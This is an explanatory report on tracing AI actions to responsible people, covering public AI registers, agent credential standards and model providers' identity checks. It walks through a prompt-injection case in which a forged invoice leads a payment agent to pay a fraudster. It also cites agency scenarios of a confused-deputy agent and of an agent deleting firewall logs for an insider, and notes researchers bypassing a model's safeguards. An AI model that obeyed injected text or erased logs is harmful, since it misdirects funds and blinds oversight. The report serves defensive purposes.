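Agencies have a reason to prefer the narrow reading, since the label brings work and a deadline. Several changed their inventories around 3 April, some adding detail and others removing the label. In the 2024 round, agencies had avoided the deadline by getting extensions of up to a year for 206 of the 227 flagged uses in the first list, according to MeriTalk. Outsiders can see inventory changes only if they keep old copies. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) first appeared on 10 February, and its current spreadsheet is dated 4 May, nearly three weeks after OMB last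 updated the combined file.

### What have official audits checked?

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty had reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, and three had reported none. GAO compared the entries with the government's instructions, analysed supporting data and interviewed officials. Five agencies had provided all the required information. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Some entries lacked required items such as the stage of development, and two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided weren't AI.

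GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories. Its status page still lists all the recommendations as open, but the latest notes are from August 2024, so they don't cover what agencies did for the 2024 and 2025 editions. According to the notes, the first corrections went slowly. GAO found gaps in the newer inventories that Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs submitted. Transportation submitted one prepared under the previous year's instructions. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but didn't give GAO a copy to review.

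GAO's method could find faults in entries, but it was poorly suited to finding systems with no entry. To find those, auditors would have to search for them the way a company searches for its own unregistered systems. We can therefore learn a good deal from GAO's findings about the quality of the federal inventory, but little about its coverage.

The Netherlands Court of Audit came closer to measuring coverage. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), it asked 70 government organisations what AI they had, and they reported 433 systems. Only 5% of these, or about 22, were in the country's public algorithm register. The organisations had no legal duty to register at the time, and some of the systems were still experiments, so leaving a system out wasn't necessarily a violation. If the organisations forgot to report some systems, the true share was probably lower, since they are unlikely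 to have registered those systems.

Requiring public bodies to register their AI tools doesn't quickly produce a complete register. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for publishing descriptions of public bodies' algorithmic tools. In February 2024, the government announced that it would make the standard a requirement for central departments. By January 2025, 33 records had been published, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. In a National Audit Office survey from autumn 2023, 37% of 87 public bodies, or about 32, already had AI in use. Some had more than one system, and departments had over a year to add others. The standard doesn't cover every tool, so these figures can't give an exact omission rate, but they strongly suggest that the register was far from complete.

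The Dutch and British figures are well over a year old, and both registers have probably grown since. The number of systems in use has surely grown too, so a larger register wouldn't necessarily be more complete. Only a new comparison like the one the Dutch auditors made could show whether registration is catching up.

### What companies have to register

Most private companies don't have to publish a list of the AI they use. The EU and New York have each introduced a narrower requirement.

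Article 49 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. High-risk areas include hiring, credit scoring and education. Article 71 makes the European Commission responsible for the database. The public will be able to read most of it, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but that year an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. The database is therefore unlikely to contain much information about the market before 2028.

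Public authorities must also register their own use of a high-risk system, but private deployers generally don't have to. If 400 companies buy the same tool for ranking job applicants, the database will contain one entry from the company that made it. A rejected applicant could look up the tool's intended purpose, but not whether a particular employer had used it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large developers of "frontier" models to register. It defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and large developers as those whose annual revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. Infobae reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027 and renew every two years.

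The filing mainly identifies the company. The text published by the New York State Senate requires information about the company's owners and the names of three contacts, the first of whom must answer questions from the authorities. The airline with the refund agent would not be listed, because buying an ordinary AI application doesn't by itself make a business subject to the developer rules, as The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. The refund agent would not be listed either, even if it ran on a registered developer's model.

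The list of registered companies will probably be short, because few companies can afford to train frontier models. It is also easier to complete than an inventory of uses, since the state can find most of these companies from news coverage. Registration also supports other duties. Large developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of the models. According to The Paypers, fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state may also act against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how.

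### Do registers hold anyone to account?

Sanders and Schneier (2026) complain in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* that entries in the federal AI inventory are usually one sentence and rarely more than a paragraph. They also doubt that an ordinary citizen would ever come across the inventory, and find that the promised public consultation mostly doesn't happen. An agency can meet its duty to disclose while telling people almost nothing about how the AI affects them.

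Yet their own article shows that even a poor register is useful. They used it to find a planned system that would listen to calls to a crisis line for veterans and assess the caller's risk of suicide, and another that would predict misconduct by new prison inmates. They also saw that the State Department had retired a program for forecasting mass killings. FedScoop likewise relied on two years of entries to discover that the Palantir system had lost its safety label. In each case the register gave a journalist or researcher a specific question to put to a named agency. Publication doesn't compel an agency to respond, though, and Health and Human Services didn't answer FedScoop's question.

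The criticism that self-reporting becomes a formality is strongest where nobody checks the entries against other records. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told FedScoop that agencies don't publish their full reasoning for exceptions, so outsiders can't double-check it. Attaching heavier duties to the entries would not be enough, because the April deadline gave agencies a reason to remove the high-impact label as well as to complete missing information. Auditors could sample a few agencies each year and search their bills and login records for missing systems. This would cost far less than inspecting everything, and agencies that didn't know whether they would be chosen would have some reason to keep their lists accurate.

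Other countries require more than a list. Canada launched a federal AI register in 2025, but it also requires a risk score and an impact assessment for automated systems that make administrative decisions about people. Sanders and Schneier prefer a 2016 French law that requires authorities to tell people when an algorithm was used in a decision about them and to let them appeal to a human. Telling people can also reveal gaps in a register without an audit. For example, a woman who learns that software helped refuse her benefit claim can check whether the register lists it.

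## How can an AI action be traced to a responsible person?

A register can show that a company runs a payment agent, but not who was behind a particular payment. To find that person, an investigator has to rely on the credentials that people and programs used at the time, because a log can record only the names attached to those credentials.

Suppose the furniture maker extends its expense agent to supplier invoices and adds a second agent that can send payments. On 12 November 2026 an employee, Priya Shah, asks the expense agent to pay invoice 7731, for £2,400 of oak. The expense agent checks the invoice and calls the payment agent, which instructs the company's payment system. A week later the timber merchant complains that the payment has not arrived. The money went to an account the merchant does not recognise. The head of accounts payable opens the payment log, and he can learn more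 or less from it depending on how the two agents authenticated.

### Keys and borrowed logins

The quickest arrangement is a single key for every program in the finance department. The key is a long secret string that a program sends with each request, and the payment system accepts any request that includes it. The log line would look like this:

```
2026-11-12 14:03:22  PAY  invoice=7731  amount=2400.00  key=finance-shared
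```

This proves that something with the key requested the payment. It doesn't identify the agent or the employee, and it would look the same if a former contractor had used a copy of the key. *Back to the Future*, a NIST post about identity for agents by two of the NIST concept paper's authors, warns that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Keys from a model provider have the same weakness. If both agents call their rented model with one provider key, the provider can see which customer's account sent the requests but not which agent or employee was responsible. (How carefully the provider checked the customer's identity is a separate matter.)

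Giving each employee a personal key narrows the search. The log would show "key=priya.shah", and the company could cancel that key without interrupting anyone else. But Priya may have pasted it into the expense agent's settings, a spreadsheet macro and an old test script, and any of them could have produced the log entry. If each agent has its own key instead, the log records which agent acted but not which employee gave the instruction.

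Single sign-on, which many companies implement with a protocol called OpenID Connect, provides better evidence about people. When Priya opens the expenses site, the site sends her to the company's login server, which checks her password and usually a second factor, such as a prompt on her phone. The server then gives the site a signed statement of who she is. The site checks the signature and never sees the password. The company can later use the login server's log to prove that somebody with Priya's password and phone logged in at 8:51 that morning.

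That evidence loses most of its value if Priya lends her login to the agent, or runs the agent on her laptop under her own account:

```
2026-11-12 14:03:22  PAY  invoice=7731  amount=2400.00  user=priya.shah
```

This line is worse than the first in one respect, because it looks complete. An auditor who reads it will ask Priya why she made the payment and may never look for an agent. If she blames the agent, no one can tell from the log whether she is right. According to NIST, people already commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. An agent that runs under a user's account can also do everything the user can, which is usually far more than the task requires.

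### Naming both the person and the agent

OAuth is a standard for giving a program limited access without giving it a password. Priya logs in, sees what access the expense agent is requesting, and approves it. The company's authorisation server then issues the agent an access token that specifies what the agent may do and for how long. Booth and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to outside tools and data, uses OAuth as its main way of authorising agents.

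An ordinary access token may not be enough for Priya's invoice, because two agents and at least two systems handle it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, internet standard RFC 8693) defines how a program can trade one access token for another that suits the next system. The program sends the authorisation server a credential that represents the person, and can also send a second that represents the program itself.

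If the program sends only the first credential, the new access token names Priya alone, and the payment system can't distinguish the agent from her. This is impersonation. If the program sends both credentials, the server can issue an access token that names both Priya and the agent, which is called delegation in the standard. Whether the server does so depends on its policy.

In the example, the expense agent makes one exchange so that it can call the payment agent, and the payment agent makes another so that it can call the payment system. A simplified version of the final access token would contain:

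```
{
  "sub": "priya.shah",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "scope": "invoices.pay",
  "exp": 1794492500,
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "expense-agent" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" (subject) is the person whose authority the agents are using. The "act" (actor) claim names the program that is acting now, and the "act" nested inside it names the program that acted before. "Aud" (audience) is the system that should accept the access token. "Exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 14:08:20 on the same afternoon. The payment system could then log:

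```
2026-11-12 14:03:22  PAY  invoice=7731  amount=2400.00
                     for=priya.shah  by=payment-agent  via=expense-agent
```

The head of accounts payable now knows that the company's server accepted the payment agent as acting for Priya, and that the request came through the expense agent. He can pull both agents' own logs for 14:03. He still doesn't know what Priya typed, which instance of each agent handled the request, or where the agents got the wrong account number.

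The name in the nested claim is also weaker evidence than the other two. The standard requires the payment system to disregard earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request, so it can't refuse a payment because the request came through an agent it distrusts. The nested name is meant for investigators, but even they can't fully rely on it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating the path over several exchanges. The standard also doesn't specify whether a server should merge repeated entries when one program makes two exchanges in a row, so a chain with three names may involve only two agents.

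Prasad and colleagues, of Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefonica and Aryaka, propose six versions of a more dependable chain of actors. Some disclose every actor to the receiving system, and others only a selection or the current one. Companies would probably want the choice, since sending a full chain to an outside bank reveals how they organise their software. The proposal is a draft submitted by individuals, and the body that maintains OAuth may never adopt it.

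The actor claim is only as reliable as the server's check on the program that requests it. If the payment agent authenticates with a static key, anyone who copies the key can appear in the log as "payment-agent". Software built on the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) addresses this by first checking facts about the program, such as which machine it runs on and which account started it. The program then receives a short-lived certificate with a name such as "spiffe://furniture.example/payment-agent", and uses a matching private key to prove that the certificate belongs to it.

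With SPIFFE, the log can prove that a program that passed those checks made the request, but not for whom. Parallel copies of the payment agent would usually share one name, so the certificate wouldn't show which copy acted either. To trace payments like Priya's, a company will probably need SPIFFE, or something like it, to establish which program acted, and OAuth to record whom it acted for.

### Scope, expiry and what happens when Priya leaves

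A delegated access token should permit as little as the task needs. Its scope is a list of permissions, each of which applies to every system the request names. If the expense agent requests "read" and "pay" for both the ledger and the payment system, it is requesting all four combinations, though it may need only two. Scopes can also be too crude for payments. "Invoices.pay" would permit a £90,000 payment to a stranger as well as a £2,400 payment to the timber merchant. NIST points to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows more detailed permissions. With it, the company could limit the access token to one invoice, one amount and one bank account.

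Most access tokens work for anyone who presents them, but expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy. In Jones and colleagues' examples, access tokens last for a minute or an hour. Another extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, requires the program to prove that it holds a particular private key whenever it uses the access token, so a stolen copy is useless without that key.

Revocation is harder because an exchange creates no lasting link between the old access token and the new one. Cancelling the first doesn't cancel the second unless the system is built to do that. If the company revokes Priya's original access token at 14:04, the payment agent's copy may still work until 14:08. A four-minute delay may not matter much, but a day-long one would. The server can also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that an agent uses to get new access tokens while the user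 is away. The agent could then keep working long after Priya's original login has lapsed.

These differences matter most when an employee resigns:

| What the agent uses | How the company stops it when Priya leaves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared key | Replace the key in every finance program | Priya may have a copy, and nobody wants to interrupt the whole department to replace it |
| Priya's personal key | Cancel the key | Nobody knows the agent uses it, so payments stop without warning on her last day |
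| Priya's login | Disable her account | The same, and sessions that are already open may continue |
| Delegated access token | Withdraw the delegation and any refresh token | Access tokens already issued may work until they expire |
| The agent's own identity (SPIFFE) | Disable the agent separately, if it should stop | The agent keeps running with no current employee behind it |

The last row can be a benefit, because the payment agent should outlast one clerk, provided that somebody else takes over the delegation. Booth and colleagues are considering another standard, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, which automates creating, changing and removing accounts across many systems and could do the same for agents' identities. The company should also keep a record of who "priya.shah" was, and never give the username to a later employee with the same name. Otherwise an investigator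 reading the log in 2028 may question the wrong person.

### A valid credential doesn't prove intent

Even with the best of these log lines, Priya may not have meant to send £2,400 to that account. She may have given overly broad consent in March, by clicking "allow" on a screen that said the agent could pay invoices, and never seen this one. Suppose the agents instead ask her every time, sending 40 requests each working day, and one in a thousand is fraudulent. She will see a fraudulent request about once every five weeks, and by then she will probably be clicking "allow" without reading. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it with a known attack in which criminals flood a user's phone with login prompts until the user accepts one.

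The agent may also have misunderstood Priya. If she wrote "please sort out the oak invoice", she might have wanted the agent to query the price. In that case, the company would have paid an invoice she meant to dispute, even though the credential was valid and there was no attack.

The third possibility is hostile text in something the agent read. A fraudster could have sent a copy of the invoice with an added line saying that the merchant's bank details had changed, or with an instruction to the agent in tiny print. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, so it may obey an instruction that appears in a document. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The payment agent then uses its genuine credential to make a payment that Priya never wanted, and the log still records it as "for=priya.shah".

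The "Five Eyes" countries' cybersecurity agencies, which want unregistered agents denied access, describe a similar hypothetical case in their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). A company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then exploits the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. Because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. Such an agent is known as a "confused deputy", a program with more authority than the party steering it.

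In another of their scenarios, the attacker needs no technical skill. A malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has write access across the file system, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group. A delegated access token could have helped if the system had checked the insider's permissions as well as the agent's. It wouldn't help with the forged invoice, because Priya is allowed to pay invoices.

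Better evidence of intent has to refer to the particular transaction. For payments above some limit, the payment system itself could show Priya the amount, the payee and the account number, and record her approval of those details. The agent shouldn't write that screen, because if the fraud had deceived it, it might describe the new account as the merchant's. The company would also need to keep Priya's original instruction and the document that the agent read. Even then, she might approve a plausible but false account number, as people did before there were agents.

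Finding the person who gave the instruction doesn't settle who is responsible, either. If the company let the payment agent accept new bank details without a phone call to the supplier, whoever approved that design is at least as much at fault. The agencies therefore recommend that organisations define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. An investigator needs both the log line that identifies Priya and the inventory that lists the payment agent's owner.

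### What NIST and the Five Eyes agencies recommend

The NIST concept paper of February 2026 came from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercially available products and publishes guides to them. Booth and colleagues proposed a project with five areas of interest:

- identifying agents, so that access systems can distinguish them from people;
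- authorising them, with OAuth and rules about who may do what;
- delegating access, by linking agents to specific users;
- logging, so that each action has an agent's identity attached;
- tracking data flows, including the origin of users' prompts and other inputs.

Only the last of these deals directly with the forged invoice. If the payment agent had received data showing that the new account number came from an email attachment, not the supplier list, a rule could have stopped the payment.

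Booth and colleagues asked readers about several unsettled problems. They asked how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent, and how to establish "least privilege", the minimum access a task needs, for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. They also asked what to do when an agent combines data from several sources, each of which the user is allowed to see, into an answer that the user perhaps shouldn't have.

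The project covers agents inside organisations and initially excludes external agents from untrusted sources, although NIST may take up public-facing agents later. This limit makes the project manageable, since one company can issue every credential and read every log, but it leaves out the harder cases. When a customer's own agent contacts the furniture maker, the company has little control over how that agent identifies itself and may not notice that it isn't a person. NIST says that work on credentials to link a consumer's agent to its user is still at an early stage.

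The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the advance description of a conference talk scheduled for 10 November. The centre has released a summary through its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page now uses in place of "AI".) NIST's post, which also draws on the comments and on discussions with industry, warns against five practices: sharing credentials, relying on long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under local user accounts, and depending too heavily on human approval. It reports that companies and the suppliers of identity products agree that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, linked to whoever operates them. The suppliers would profit from this, but the case of the borrowed login suggests they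 are right. Galluzzo's description calls the demonstration project "planned", and the project page lists its status as "Soliciting Comments".

The Five Eyes guidance, which the US agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is more prescriptive. The agencies want developers to give every agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates. They recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done, and having agents supply fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged action. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges or delegate without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. The agencies also recommend keeping agents in an environment where they can't write to the logs, and having a person review any request to delete log records, because a compromised payment agent could otherwise erase the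 entry that identifies it.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require human approval for high-impact actions. Read strictly, this advice would mean that the furniture maker shouldn't let its payment agent send £2,400 without human approval.

These measures don't guarantee that investigators can explain an error. In the agencies' scenario of several agents approving payments together, fragmented logs and opaque reasoning can make it hard to tell which component or design choice caused an error, even if every agent stayed within its limited role. Complete logs can also be so long and repetitive that investigators struggle to find what matters. The recommendations seem sensible, but the guidance supports them with invented scenarios and established security practice, not with measurements of how well they work on agents.

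### Do agents need a new kind of identity?

NIST sees existing standards as a foundation that needs extending. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) sets out an early version of this approach. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect with credentials for agents, so that a service can check both the agent and the person who delegated to it. It also proposes translating permissions written in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce and an auditor can read. Priya could write "pay our usual timber suppliers", and the system would turn this into a list of payees and a limit, though somebody would still have to check that the list was the one she meant.

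People working on OAuth are trying to fill in the details. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, another individual draft, McGuinness (2026) notes that the existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of credential, or to classify them by type. In the access token above, only the name indicates that "payment-agent" is an AI agent and not a simple script. NIST also mentions work on Transaction Tokens, which would carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents and help ensure that permissions shrink at each step.

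Others think extensions won't be enough. Aegis Labs (2026), a small group that responded to the concept paper, argues that identity systems designed for people and service accounts don't extend cleanly to autonomous agents. It wants a third class of actor with its own model of authorisation. One reader who commented on NIST's post objected that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Another argued that an agent may switch tools or hand work to another agent after it is authorised, so every credential can be valid even when the work no longer matches what the person approved.

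Most of the companies and organisations in the debate hold a position between the two. NIST ran a separate consultation on agent security, and Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds a consensus in the responses that NIST's existing identity guidelines are the foundation but incomplete for agents. Okta, which sells login software, asked for "first-class digital identities", and the telecoms company Ericsson suggested treating agents as "new insiders". The OpenID Foundation (2026), which publishes OpenID Connect, said in its own response that agents and their users expect detailed answers from identity systems, but the systems are still maturing.

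Both sides want agents to stop using people's logins, so they disagree less than the phrase "a new kind of identity" suggests. Inside one company, extended versions of existing standards can probably show which program acted and for whom. A third class of actor would make agents easier to pick out in a log, but a standard field for the type of actor would do much the same with less disruption. The objections about drift and misuse are stronger, but they concern authorisation and intent, so a new identity system would not have stopped an agent that accepted the forged invoice from sending the £2,400.

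The case for something new is stronger when an agent deals with outside parties. The furniture maker's authorisation server can vouch for its payment agent within the company, but an outside supplier has no particular reason to trust that server, and the chain of names may end at the company's boundary. The supplier would need an identifier it could check itself and a way to reach whoever is responsible for the agent.

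## What does verifying users at the model provider achieve?

The company that runs the model behind Priya's agents can't see her employer's login records, and all it knows about its customers is what it asked them for. That may be only an email address, or it may include a passport, a company registration and a description of the work.

### From an email address to a stated purpose

Verifying an email address shows that the user could read messages sent to it when they signed up. The provider can block the account, but the same person can return with another address. A payment card is better evidence of identity because a bank has usually checked who holds it. However, the provider doesn't see the bank's records, and the card may be stolen.

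Verifying an organisation establishes that it exists and that the applicant is authorised to act for it. The furniture maker's provider would learn a legal name and a contact, but nothing about the other 899 employees. Verifying an individual usually means comparing a photograph of the person's face with a government document. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* says that Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, for such checks. The checks may happen during safety or compliance reviews, or when someone tries to use certain features, but Anthropic gives no specific examples of what triggers them.

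For dangerous capabilities, providers also ask what the customer wants to do. They have gone furthest in cybersecurity, where a defender and an attacker may send the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone who wants to repair the code or someone who wants to break into a system that runs it. Since the text doesn't show which, the provider tries to find out more about who sent it.

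### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched this programme in February 2026. Its ordinary models refuse or interrupt some security work, and approved users meet fewer refusals. By April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it wanted to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access, and would rely on objective criteria such as "know your customer" checks, which banks use when someone opens an account.

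The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. OpenAI accepts individuals and organisations for Daybreak Blue, which covers work such as analysing malware and testing whether a fix works. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply for it. Applicants may have to describe their security work, and a large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

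Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check includes a government document and signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

OpenAI relies mostly on what customers declare about their purpose, because it has no document to check that against, whereas it can check a face against a passport. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, a customer warrants that its answers are true and agrees to report any material change and to give access only to its own staff. OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion without a refund, and its usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. Automated monitors also check for suspicious activity and can block even approved users.

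People can lose access without doing anything suspicious, simply by letting a paid plan lapse or removing the security key. OpenAI apologises on its help page for a technical fault in its verification process. After the fault, it removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their holders to apply again, but didn't promise to approve them.

### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic started by choosing who could use Claude Mythos Preview. It had decided against releasing the model generally because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in April, the company gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

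In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet security requirements.

It could now at least apply, because in October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers and began moving Glasswing members into the highest, Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that individuals can get only the lowest tier, Defense Access, and that Anthropic reviews every new applicant for the highest with the US government. Anthropic has to be able to confirm who an organisation is and what it does. It also considers whether somebody could compel the organisation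 to hand over its access, and whether its main customers are armed forces, intelligence agencies or police. These are judgements about risk, and reasonable reviewers could disagree.

Anthropic requires members to let it keep data so that it can look for misuse, and by default people review what the automated monitors flag. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a default retention period of 30 days for Mythos models, though some customers have exemptions. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to one customer, limits the approval to a single account and the uses described in the application. Anthropic can narrow or revoke the approval if the customer's activity goes outside those limits.

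Anthropic is also phasing out the static keys that make an agent's actions hard to trace. Members with Defense Access have until 15 December 2026 to stop using them, and in the meantime each key expires after seven days.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

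On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). That evening Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running.

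Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic later linked the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5. Most of the public detail about the government's concern comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the concern look minor.

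According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an order about foreigners led to a shutdown for Americans because the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The June 12 statement doesn't explain this.

Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* says that both models were disabled for everyone for 18 days. The 18 days run from the directive to 30 June, when the government lifted the controls. However, Fable 5 returned a day later, on 1 July, and Mythos 5 returned sooner for some US organisations, after the government gave its approval on 26 June. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of these organisations at around 100.

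Nationality checks don't appear in company or press accounts of how the ban ended. Anthropic trained an additional safeguard that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often. Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reports that the Commerce Secretary lifted the ban on Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

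### Should providers have known everyone's nationality?

The directive applied by nationality, so it barred a Canadian engineer working in Ohio but allowed an American on holiday in Paris. Most of what a provider holds about its customers would not have established their nationality. An internet address gives a rough location, and a card gives a billing address. Even many government documents, such as a typical driving licence, don't show citizenship.

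Anthropic had chosen every organisation that used Mythos 5 and still had to switch it off for all of them. Vetting an organisation evidently didn't tell Anthropic which employees were foreign. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that such controls may also cover requests that reach a model through internal tools and autonomous agents. If Priya's expense agent had called Fable 5, Anthropic would have needed to know her nationality as well as the furniture maker's. A delegated access token could carry that information, but only if her employer had recorded it and agreed to send it.

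Biometric Update sees the episode as evidence of a gap in identity verification infrastructure. The gap was real, but filling it by verifying everyone would do more harm than good. Anthropic said that Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people. Collecting proof of citizenship from all of them would create a very attractive target for thieves and shut out people without passports, in order to prepare for a kind of order that the government had never issued before. A more modest option is to have business customers show in advance that they can restrict a model to permitted staff. Some of them already restrict access to other export-controlled technology this way.

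Governments can also base orders on the records providers keep. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A provider with a list of vetted partners can follow such a request within hours.

### Fraudulent, stolen and shared accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, so that they could train their own models on the answers. Claude wasn't available in China. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so counting each account's use separately would probably not have exposed the operation.

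An identity check would have made it more expensive. If each account needed a different document and a matching face, the companies would have had to find thousands of willing or deceived people. A well-funded company could perhaps still recruit a few hundred, which may be enough for some purposes. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

Criminals can also steal a genuine user's verified account. OpenAI's security keys address this because the secret never leaves the physical key, so a thief can't copy it remotely. The FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* argues that this makes a compromised account much harder and more expensive to resell. The alliance promotes this type of key, but its reasoning is sound, though it doesn't cover a verified researcher who logs in and lets somebody else use the account.

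### A customer's own customers

If the airline with the refund agent passes every check, the provider knows the airline's identity but not that of a passenger who tries to misuse the agent. The provider sees only another request from the airline's account. OpenAI acknowledges that it may have less direct visibility into users who reach its models through other companies' platforms.

Both companies mainly forbid this in their cyber programmes. OpenAI doesn't let members build Daybreak into anything their customers use. Anthropic makes an exception for approved services in which the member's staff run the model and the customer receives only the finished work, such as a report or repaired code. It isn't yet accepting applications for products that customers operate themselves.

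Most businesses that deploy AI can't follow such a rule. An airline's refund agent, for example, is useless if passengers can't use it. The airline has to record which passenger was in each session and be able to block individual passengers, so that it can trace a suspicious request the provider reports and stop the person responsible. Without those records and controls, the provider can only close the airline's whole account or tolerate the abuse.

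### People who can't pass the checks

OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it turns down anyone under 18. Anthropic considers the laws of the country where an organisation operates. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may therefore be unable to get the tools that a bank uses to examine the volunteer's code. People excluded from these programmes can still use Anthropic's ordinary models to review code, look for flaws in their own software and repair known problems.

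Passing an identity check doesn't guarantee approval either. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing the Persona check and then repeatedly being told they couldn't be verified or were ineligible. Anthropic's programme had accepted the same person at once. One complaint isn't evidence of how common such refusals are, but it illustrates Biometric Update's observation that each provider sets its own criteria for a trusted user. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. An independent reviewer who could see the reasons would help wrongly refused applicants without showing attackers how to pass.

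### Models that need no account

All these checks depend on the user having to go through the provider. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately. The developer can't recall copies or see who uses them. Kimi K2.7, from a family of downloadable models, was one of the models that reproduced the Amazon researchers' demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Someone who lost access to Fable 5 in June could probably have obtained that particular capability without showing identification.

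The case for trusted access therefore rests largely on timing. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. Until then, defenders have a head start, but its value depends on how quickly they repair the flaws they find. Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing them is now the bottleneck.

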